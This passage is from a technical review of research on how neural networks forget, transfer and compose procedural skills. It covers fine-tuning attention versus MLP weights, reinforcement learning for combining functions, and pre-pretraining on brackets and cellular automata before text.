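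### A check on a pretrained language model

Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They trained it on three procedural tasks: predicting the output of a program, turning a conversation into a software request, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. They measured retention with factual questions that the model had answered correctly before this training.

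With QK updates, the model reached 29.4 percent accuracy on program outputs and retained 67.2 percent of the facts. With VO updates, it reached 29.2 percent and retained 33.0 percent, and with MLP updates, it reached 21.1 percent and retained 6.8 percent. So QK and VO updates again worked about equally well for learning the task, but VO updates again caused more forgetting. MLP updates were much better for learning new facts. After training on about 15,000 of them, the model could recall 92.2 percent with MLP updates, 30.0 percent with VO updates and 1.0 percent with QK updates. With MLP updates, it also kept most of its procedural skill, except at following passages that contradict its knowledge.

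The order of VO and the MLPs was reversed, however, with the model forgetting more facts under MLP updates than under VO updates on all three procedural tasks. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks draw on factual knowledge and therefore act as a mild form of replay, which protects access but not storage. This would match their result with 1 percent replay, but they did not test this explanation in Qwen. The MLPs also have far more parameters than VO in this model, and the experiment had no restricted version of the MLPs to control for that. Some retention scores are also imprecise because the model could initially answer only 157 questions in one of the three sets.

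### Losing the link to a task

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that much apparent forgetting is a loss of what they call task alignment, the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. They pretrained a network on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

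To test whether the network had lost facts about people after learning something new, researchers retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100 percent when they retrained it during the first 150 steps of the new training and 96 percent when they waited until the end. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so the network must have kept nearly all the facts.

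Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the forgetting. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the original people after the network had learned more than 99 percent of the new answers.

| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Replay of examples generated by the network | 19% |
| Freezing the lowest layers | 44% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 77% |

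The poor result for generated examples seems to contradict Marek and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Any correct sum helps a network remember how to add, even if that sum never appeared in training, whereas a question about an invented person helps only if the network also produces the right answer. Fewer than 20 percent of the examples that Zheng and colleagues' network generated were well formed, distinct and true to the original data.

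Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give a possible mechanism. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, and divided the possible answers to each question between the groups. For instance, people in A came from one half of the cities and people in B from the other. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

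The new training had raised the scores of all the answers in B's half together. Suppose the correct city for someone in A has a score of 10, another city in A's half has 7, and a city in B's half has 5. If the new training adds 8 to the score of every city in B's half, the last city rises to 13 and the network wrongly chooses it. The network still ranks the correct city above the others in A's half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute that decline to changes that differ from fact to fact, and regard it as the real loss.

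In their attention-only network, the VO weights carried most of the shared shift and the QK weights contributed little, which may be why VO updates were so destructive in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The shift does not always reverse during training. When Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on facts about invented people, its recall of older facts fell and then recovered, but when they used facts about real products, it never recovered. Even then, they could restore most of the old facts by removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

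### How far the outputs move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) predict forgetting from how much the network's outputs change. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers with reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. At the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

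Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a network's outputs moved during training with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's old probability to its new one, weighting each output by its old probability. If a network gave two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, changing them to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.04, while swapping the original probabilities gives 1.76. They computed the divergence only on inputs from the new task, so researchers can use it without access to the old data.

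For a controlled test, they trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network could solve the digit task in many ways, because any even digit counted as a correct answer for any picture of an even digit. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of how much the weights had changed. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

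Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would move the outputs least. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation, because they changed the labels and kept the training method the same. They do not know why moving the outputs further on the new task should harm performance on an old one.

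Other results support only part of this account. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and traced the advantage to training on the network's own current outputs. An explicit penalty on the KL divergence made little difference in most of their comparisons. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), such a penalty had inconsistent effects. After training on synthetic news articles, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 36 percent on hard mathematics with the penalty and 24 percent without it, compared with 37 percent originally. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 65 percent on following instructions with the penalty and 68 percent without it, compared with 85 percent originally.

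In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting when they used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on a sequence of recent, varied tasks. They prove that the divergence on inputs from the old task limits how far performance on that task can fall. For single-token answers scored right or wrong, a divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of at most 10 percentage points. The divergence on the new task does not limit the drop unless the two tasks are similar.

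### What would tell the explanations apart

In all three lines of work, how well a network learns something new does not determine how much it forgets. QK and VO learned the new search equally well, frozen and unfrozen networks both learned the new biographies, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy. The explanations are partly compatible, because a shift towards the new answers would change the output distribution and break the link to the old task, and it could come mainly from changes in VO.

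Depth-first search is a hard case for Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, because each problem has only one correct answer under the generator's rules. Two networks that give this answer with high confidence have nearly the same outputs on the new task, so the divergence is unlikely to explain why one kept 54 percent of its memory and the other 19 percent. The divergence could still differ somewhat between them, because it also depends on the small probabilities they give to wrong answers, but Peng and colleagues do not report it.

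One experiment could test all three explanations. It would take the networks that learned depth-first search without replay, measure their divergence on both kinds of data, and retrain them on a small share of the old sequences. If Zheng and colleagues' explanation accounts for most of the forgetting, the networks should recover almost all their memory of the remaining sequences, whichever module was updated. If Peng and colleagues are right about storage and access, networks with VO updates should recover much more than networks with MLP updates. If forgetting depends on divergence on the new task, that divergence should predict the initial forgetting equally well for every module. Letting the search accept neighbours in any order would make this last test fairer, because networks could then solve the task while moving their outputs by different amounts.

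## Testing transfer to related, longer and recombined problems

A network that retains an algorithm may still be unable to apply it to any problem but the one it learned. Researchers test this with related operations, such as subtraction after addition; longer inputs, such as 12-digit numbers after 10-digit ones; and new combinations of familiar steps, such as reversing a string and then sorting it. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

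### How to split the data

To test transfer to a related operation, an experimenter might train one network on addition, then train both it and an untrained network on part of the subtraction table. If the addition training helps, the first network will solve the held-out entries sooner or need less of the table to do so.

A length test uses problem lengths that were left out of training. For example, a network might train on numbers of up to 10 digits and then be tested on numbers of 11 to 20 digits. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the input. If no training input reached position 40, the vector for that position is untrained, and the network may fail there even if it has learned the rule. Starting the shorter problems at random positions during training avoids this.

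Testing on new combinations takes more planning. Suppose there are ten functions on strings, such as reversing, sorting and doubling every letter. They form 100 ordered pairs, counting each function followed by itself, of which 60 are for training and 40 are held out. If the split is random, one function might rarely come second in training, and a failure on held-out pairs where it comes second would be hard to interpret.

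A simple solution is to arrange the functions around a circle in random order and hold out every pair whose functions are one or two places apart. Each function has four such neighbours, which gives 40 held-out pairs. In the other 60, every function comes first six times and second six times. This method also keeps both orders of a pair on the same side of the split. Reversing a string and doubling its letters gives the same result in either order, so training on one order would give the network the answers for the other.

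Some held-out pairs may still be easier than they look. For example, reversing a string before sorting it doesn't affect the result, so a network that ignores the first step gets the right answer. The experimenter can find such pairs by running all 100 pairs on many strings and comparing the outputs with those of the single functions and the trained pairs.

The test should use new strings for both trained and held-out pairs, so that the difference between the two scores measures how much accuracy drops when the combination is new. If accuracy on single functions is 95 percent and errors are independent, accuracy on pairs should be at most about 90 percent. Using 1,000 strings per pair gives 40,000 test questions but still only 40 new combinations, so the experiment is worth repeating with the functions in a different order around the circle.

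A stricter design holds out functions instead of pairs. With five functions for training and five for testing, there are 25 training pairs and 25 test pairs, and no training pair includes a test function.

### From one modular operation to another

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between operations modulo 97. They trained a one-layer transformer on one operation until it grokked, then froze either the embedding, which holds the vectors for the numbers, or the body, which is everything between the embedding and the final matrix that produces the scores. They then trained a new network around the frozen part on another operation.

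With a frozen embedding, addition and subtraction sped up each other's learning, but addition and multiplication slowed each other's learning. With a frozen body, addition and multiplication sped it up. Nguyen's later analysis of multiplication as the addition of discrete logarithms explains this well, because a network with an addition body can learn multiplication by arranging its number vectors in the order of the logarithms, which a frozen addition embedding makes impossible.

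Surprisingly, a frozen subtraction body did not help a new network learn any of the three operations, even subtraction. The algorithm in that body clearly suits subtraction, so training must have failed to find number vectors that worked with it. Two operations may therefore share an algorithm even when transfer between them fails.

The table shows the smallest share of the operation table from which networks grokked more complicated operations. The smallest share in these experiments was 30 percent.

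| New operation | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* | 50% | 30% | 30% | failed | 30% |
| *ab* + *b* | 50% | failed | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (*a* + *b*)³ | 30% | 30% | failed | failed | failed |
| *a*³ + *ab* | 90% | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Frozen parts helped with the simple expressions but mostly hurt performance on the cubic ones. Freezing makes the test severe because the new network cannot adapt the parts it receives. In experiments by Both and colleagues, where all the weights could change, training on easier operations helped networks learn addition.

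Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on several operations at once. Networks trained on a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication needed a larger share of each table than networks trained on any one of them alone. But *a*² + *ab* + *b*², which required 80 percent of the table when trained alone, became easier to learn alongside *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)². They attribute this to similar representations. The expression is also half the sum of the other two, so a network that can compute those needs to learn little more to compute it.

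### Longer inputs

In 2023, Zhou and others proposed a way to predict which algorithms transformers will extend to longer inputs. They used RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into transformer weights. RASP-L leaves out operations that transformers seem to have trouble learning, such as most arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only at the training lengths.

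Transformers trained to copy strings could copy longer ones than they had seen in training when all the letters were different, but not when letters repeated. If all the letters are different, a short program can copy a string of any length by looking up the letter it just wrote in the original and writing the next one. If letters repeat, as in "abac", the program must also keep track of positions, because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and "c" in another.

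Ordinary addition is hard for a similar reason. The two units digits are three places apart in 48 + 57 but four places apart in 148 + 257, so the network has to calculate the position of the corresponding digit. Labelling the digits, as in "a4 b8 + a5 b7", lets it match them by label. Writing the answer backwards also helps with the carries. Zhou and others used such format changes to get much better length generalisation on addition.

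The conjecture is slightly circular, since RASP-L excludes some operations because transformers learn them poorly. Its success in suggesting new formats is therefore better evidence than its fit to tasks that researchers already knew to be easy or hard.

Later work has tested longer inputs separately from longer procedures. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. The models performed either a single operation on a structure or a series of operations, each on the result of the one before. They were trained on structure sizes or series lengths of 5 to 10 and tested on up to 30. Accuracy fell much more sharply for longer series than for larger structures, because one early mistake can make every later result wrong.

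The training method also mattered. Models trained on worked solutions did well at the training lengths but deteriorated quickly on longer problems, while models trained by reinforcement learning held up better.

### The order in which arithmetic skills form

The benefit of writing numbers backwards depends on the task. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. A person would start with the units and carry upwards, but the networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. They also learned faster with the ordinary format, so reversing the digits to suit the usual written method can slow learning. The experiment measured learning speed at a fixed length, so it doesn't contradict the results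 on longer numbers.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what the network can predict at each stage. A large hundreds digit in one number makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the network can start improving on the thousands digit immediately. The units digit of one number, by itself, gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other numbers are random. It becomes informative once the network knows something about the carry. With two numbers, for example, if one units digit is 1 and the units produce a carry, the other must be 9 and the sum ends in 0.

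To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, and their error rate on those digits stayed close to the 90 percent expected from guessing. The random digits might have disrupted training in some other way, so the researchers also kept the correct answers and left the thousands digit out of the loss. Accuracy on the lower digits was still near chance. Learning the top digit evidently helps the network learn the others, even though the written method starts with the lowest digit.

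Skills that develop at the same time can also interfere with each other. When networks learned to compare two four-digit numbers, they first learned to use the thousands digit, then temporarily got worse at it while learning when to answer "equal". In a sorting task, networks sometimes mixed the digits of different numbers, so 5231 and 5248 might become 5238 and 5241. Zhao and colleagues call this reversed or parallel learning "shattered compositionality". The networks eventually learned addition, so an unusual learning order doesn't by itself prevent a correct final solution. The mixing errors are more troubling because they became more common when test problems differed from the training data.

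### Learning a combined task after its parts

If a network reuses what it has learned, learning the parts of a task should reduce the data it needs to learn the whole. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training LLaMA-style models from scratch on four combined tasks and their parts.

In one task, the model receives a list of words and a starting word. The last two characters of each word match the first two of another, so the model can follow a chain through the list. For each word in the chain, it has to write the word immediately to the right in the list. The subtasks are copying a list, copying it backwards, following a chain, and a "verbose" version of the full task in which the model writes both the word in the chain and its neighbour.

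The model learned all the parts, but it needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as all the parts required together. Models trained without the parts needed about as much data, so knowing the parts hardly helped. The other three tasks, which included multiplying long numbers, also took more data than their parts combined. A simple search program given the parts as ready-made operations found the right combination from a single example.

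The result shows that these models learned inefficiently, but the difficulty may lie as much in the output format as in combining skills. The verbose version and the full task follow the same chain through the same list, but the model writes down the words it passes through only in the verbose version. The full task took at least ten times as much data. Hidden intermediate steps were evidently a large part of the problem, because a model with 28 million parameters learned the task from 300,000 examples when Thomm and colleagues trained some of its middle layers to predict intermediate results. The ordinary model, with 150 million parameters, scored zero with the same amount of data.

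Transfer in the other direction was somewhat better. A model that had learned the full task still needed 25,000 to 50,000 examples to learn the verbose version, but a new model needed more. He et al. found a similar asymmetry with reinforcement learning. Training on series of operations improved or at least preserved performance on single operations, whereas training on single operations did little for performance on series. The difference was greatest when the model had to work on separate branches of a problem and then merge the results.

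### Whether reinforcement learning creates new combinations

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A common test is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@1,000, it has probably just made rare correct answers more common.

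Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 string functions that had meaningless names, such as "func_16". They first taught the language model Llama-3.1-8B all 25 functions. They then trained it on pairs built from some of the functions, using reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Finally, they tested it on combinations of the other functions, as in the stricter design above.

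| Training after the model had learned the functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates answers and trains on the correct ones, so it uses the same problems as reinforcement learning but doesn't learn from its mistakes. Only reinforcement learning on pairs of functions led to much success with three functions, and accuracy on four functions also rose from 1 to 15 percent. With five functions, the reinforcement-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 after 1,024 attempts.

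Before this training, the model left out one of the functions in more than half of its wrong answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never left one out, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

Accuracy still fell faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. Under that assumption, 64 percent accuracy on pairs corresponds to 80 percent per step, which would give 51 percent on three functions and 41 percent on four. Accuracy probably fell faster because some functions double the length of the string, so later steps receive longer and less familiar inputs. Deeper combinations in this task therefore partly test how well the model handles longer strings.

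The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Models that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17 percent of three-number puzzles, and 35 percent after reinforcement learning on string functions alone. A model without those basic skills failed completely.

Countdown can also help to separate how operations are combined from how long the problem is. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) classified solutions by their structure. Both (8 − 3) × (6 + 1) and 8 − (3 × (6 + 1)) use four numbers, but the first has two independent parts and the second is a chain. Models learned balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones, and chains that nest to the right remained difficult. The models also produced correct solutions with structures absent from training, which is better evidence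 of recombination than success with more numbers.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) had a model reduce a string to a single symbol using known rules, which let them check every step of its solution. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The model trained only on single steps of this kind, but during reinforcement learning it began to combine them, turning "bae" directly into "a", for example. These combined steps became more common than single ones after about 12,500 rounds of training.

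The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. However, the problems were hard because the ordinary solution did not fit within the 256-token limit, so the original model might have solved some of them with more space. Reinforcement learning produced valid shortcuts, which are new behaviour but not necessarily an ability to solve problems that the original model could not have solved in principle.

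The experiment also suggests why rejection fine-tuning does worse. A correct answer can contain invalid steps that don't spoil the result, and rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy them too. Reinforcement learning compares correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, so steps that are more common in the incorrect ones become less likely. Both methods produced many shortcuts, but a much larger share were valid with reinforcement learning.

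### Why the results conflict

In other experiments, models showed little or no ability to combine skills in new ways. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved greatly on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions, since the models in both studies had not practised combining what they learned.

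In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic modulo 11 with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five smaller ones. Accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it did not improve at all, even though the model could solve the smaller problems separately.

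The starting point for reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. These methods typically sample a group of answers to each problem and compare their rewards, so they have nothing to compare when every answer is wrong. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled eight answers at a time, so a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would get a correct answer in only about 8 percent of groups. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which are easier to solve by chance than chains of three to five. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning similarly stayed below 3 percent accuracy on problems with four string functions. A model that first trained on examples of combinations reached about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 percent with half as much training data in total.

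Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied problem difficulty directly, using 100-million-parameter models pretrained on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems in the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, provided its training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, at 11 to 14 operations. Studies that use problems that are either familiar to the model or far too hard for it will therefore tend to find that reinforcement learning adds nothing new.

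The models also needed some exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a setting made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to it. At 1 percent it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations.

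Exposure to several methods can matter as much as exposure to the parts. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained models to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After fine-tuning on problems with two to five steps, they used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. The score of the model trained on both methods rose from 47.0 to 95.7 percent, largely because it learned which method suited which problem. The score of the model trained only on the forward method barely improved, from 57.0 to 58.3 percent. A large gain after reinforcement learning therefore does not always show that a model has learned a new combination.

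### Deeper proofs and ordinary benchmarks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much training a model needs to solve deeper problems. Their generator, ScaleLogic, produces sets of facts and rules with four possible conclusions, of which exactly one follows. A problem's depth is the number of levels in its proof. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning and counted the training steps it took to reach 90 percent accuracy.

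The number of training steps grew as a power of the depth. With simple if-then rules, the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. With rules that also included "and", "or", "not" and "for all", the exponent was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training. With rules that used only if-then and "and", doubling the depth took about 2.5 times as much training when depth increased gradually, but about 5 times as much when the model trained only on the deepest problems.

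Training on the richest rules raised the model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 49.4 to 60.1 percent, while models trained on the simplest rules levelled off at about 52 percent. Yet on ScaleLogic's own problems, even the models trained on the deepest proofs fell to chance accuracy (25 percent) at about three times their training depth.

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks do not require ever deeper proofs of the same kind. The model may have learned to check several possibilities or write longer solutions, which would help with many problems without giving it a procedure that works at any depth. Wang and colleagues saw long written reasoning emerge during training, although they started with Qwen3-4B in a mode that does not normally produce it. Some of the benchmark gain may therefore come from reasoning the model could already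 produce in its other mode. Testing the original model in that mode, with the same length limit, would show how much of the gain this explains.

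## Testing whether procedural data helps a network learn language

Most of the transfer tests so far went from one procedural task to another. Researchers have also trained networks briefly on procedural data before ordinary text, to see whether the networks then learn language faster or better. They call this first phase procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining.

Predicting text takes some skills that don't depend on vocabulary, such as finding something mentioned earlier or keeping track of nested clauses. A network can practise these on strings of brackets, which contain no words or facts, and might then have less to learn from text.

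### The experiment and its controls

The experimenter first trains a network on procedural data, such as brackets, stack instructions or sorting, and then continues training it on text. If the procedural symbols have no counterpart in the text vocabulary, the experimenter usually replaces the token vectors with new random ones and keeps only the attention and MLP layers. A comparison network starts from random weights and trains on the same text.

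The result depends heavily on whether the procedural tokens are added to the text or replace some of it. Suppose the comparison network trains on 1,000 million tokens of text. In an additive experiment, the other network trains on the same text plus 50 million procedural tokens. In a compute-matched experiment, it trains on 50 million procedural tokens and only 950 million tokens of text, if every token takes the same compute to process. A gain in the additive experiment means that the procedural data helped, while a gain in the compute-matched experiment means that they helped more than the text they replaced would have, which is much harder to achieve. Jiang and colleagues also measure how much text they can leave out before the procedurally pretrained network falls behind the comparison network.

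Shuffled sequences and shuffled weights serve as controls here, as they did on the small algorithmic tasks. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether procedural data help simply by making attention more selective. In a network without procedural pretraining, they used a penalty to make three attention heads as selective as heads trained on the stack task. That network did much worse at recall than one with the stack-trained heads.

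Experiments with language need one more control, a network that trains on extra text instead of procedural data in its first phase. Without it, any benefit might come from the additional training.

### Gains in predicting text

The network whose recall improved so much after training on brackets had two layers and a width of 16, and it was tested on another procedural task. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks with 124 million parameters on text. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a network needed only 55 percent of the 655 million tokens of web text to match the comparison network's loss. The share was 67 percent for computer code and 86 percent for mathematics problems.

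At 1.3 billion parameters, the network needed 66 percent of the web text. When it trained on all the text, procedural pretraining lowered its perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a value of 28.8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens. These networks trained on only about 5 tokens of web text per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is about 20, and a head start matters more in a short run. They also trained on text without a warm-up, the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, which may have disadvantaged the randomly initialised networks.

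Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained for longer and on a different kind of data in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, with a single rule determining each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. Their grid has 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and the rule is a small, untrained neural network with random weights. The generator draws a new rule for each sequence and records the grid at successive steps. It discards sequences that a standard compression program can shrink to half their size or less, since these are too predictable. Each 2 × 2 block of cells becomes one of 10,000 possible tokens, so a grid takes 36 tokens. To predict the next grid, the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

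Training on 164 million of these tokens lowered perplexity on web text by 8.6 percent in a model with 400 million parameters. On a different text collection, the gain grew from 4 percent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 percent at 3 billion, even though the larger model trained on 98 billion tokens of text. Simpler automata helped more with code, while more complex ones helped more with mathematics and web text.

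Training on automaton data even helped more than training on extra text. Lee and colleagues gave one comparison model 1.6 billion additional tokens of text, almost ten times the amount of automaton data, but the automaton-trained model still had 5 percent lower perplexity. This is so surprising that the comparison may have disadvantaged the model given extra text.

### The effect of the starting weights

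Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the 400-million-parameter experiment and found a gain of 5.4 percent. They then changed only the scale of the random initial token vectors. The entries of these vectors originally had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.02 for the other weights. When they used 0.02 for the token vectors too, the model without procedural pretraining improved by 9.0 percent, and the model with it was no longer better than the one without.

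The results don't establish why the scale of the token vectors matters so much. When these vectors are large, the layers may at first add too little to the vectors passing through them, and procedural pretraining may help by enlarging the layers' weights. Shuffling the pretrained weights before training on text would test this, because shuffling preserves their sizes.

Stern and colleagues did not search for the best amount of automaton data in this reproduction, but they did in another additive experiment. That experiment used a 336-million-parameter model and three schemes for setting the starting weights, with learning rates tuned for each combination. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata lowered the loss, even compared with the best model trained without them. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared under the best scheme but remained under the other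 two. Procedural data therefore taught the models something useful about language, but a well-initialised model could learn it from a moderate amount of text.

Stern and colleagues' results also help explain why extra text performed poorly. Lee and colleagues train the text control in two phases, each with its own learning-rate schedule, and reset the optimiser's running averages of past gradients in between. Stern and colleagues found that this reset raised the control's final loss, and they recommend training the text control continuously.

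### Giving procedural data a share of the compute

In their compute-matched experiments, Stern and colleagues used up to 10 percent of a fixed compute budget for the first phase. They measured loss on web text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions. The table shows results for three budgets, with 5 percent used for the first phase. They searched for the best model size and learning rates separately in each case.

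| First phase | Smallest budget | 3 times larger | 9 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Cellular automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Text from another web collection | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Estimate if 5% of compute went to waste | 0.9820 | 0.9259 | 0.8756 |

The last row assumes that the loss follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 calculated from the first row. In a compute-matched test, procedural data can help and still raise the loss, if they help less than the text they replace. Here the models did slightly worse than if the 5 percent had been wasted, so the results show no sign of such a benefit.

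Procedural data might still be worth using when text is scarce. Stern and colleagues tested this by limiting the text to 100 million distinct tokens, which could be repeated. Using any share of the compute for procedural data again raised the loss. But the best model size without procedural data was 561 million parameters, and at that size the compute budget allowed only about three passes through the text. Earlier work they cite found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text. A larger budget that allowed dozens of passes would be a harder test of repetition.

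For a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, replacing 1 percent of the tokens with bracket or automaton data did not improve its loss on web text or its average score on 22 benchmarks.

### Skills that the loss can miss

Loss on text is an average over all tokens, so it may hardly change when a model gets better at a skill that few tokens require. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) studied one candidate for such a skill, answering questions that take several steps. For example, to name the birthplace of a film's director, a model must first identify the director. They trained models with 135 million parameters on the stack task, then on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text, and finally on one of three sets of questions. The stack task added only about 1 percent to the pretraining tokens.

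They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The stack task raised the score on the MuSiQue questions from 38.1 to 42.0, and the scores on the other two sets by 2.2 and 0.9 points. Scores rose even though the loss on text was about the same with and without the stack task. At 360 million parameters, scores improved on two of the three sets, but this comparison used only one pretraining run per method. The gains came mainly from questions in which each step needs the result of the one before. Questions that compare or combine separate facts showed no consistent benefit.

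A small change to the procedural task removed the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues kept the instructions but made "pop" remove the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", a stack holds A and C, while a queue holds B and C. Models trained first on the queue did worse on the questions than models with no procedural pretraining.

A likely reason is that the queue task can be solved just by counting. If there are five pops, the answer is every item after the fifth push. In a stack, each pop cancels a particular earlier push, and the model has to work out which one. Listing the stack's remaining items in random order preserved much of the benefit, which suggests that tracking which items remain matters more than reproducing their order.

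Shinnick and colleagues also used Allen-Zhu's task of following links from node to node. Small models trained on the stack task before text learned to follow up to four links almost perfectly, while those trained only on text still made errors at four. In models that went straight from the stack task to link-following, shuffling the stack-trained weights preserved only part of the advantage.

Other procedural data may have similar effects. According to Shinnick and colleagues, a 2026 study by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino found that training models first on formal derivations (step-by-step proofs in symbolic logic) changed how they later acquired skills. The benefits lasted through training on about 400 tokens of text per parameter, 20 times the ratio Shinnick and colleagues used.

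### Retrieval or grammar?

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of procedural pretraining by model size. Its models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, and each trained on 21 billion tokens from one of four text mixtures. Before that, some models trained on about 1 billion tokens of brackets, in which pairs of different types could cross, as in "( [ ) ]", and others trained on the same amount of extra text.

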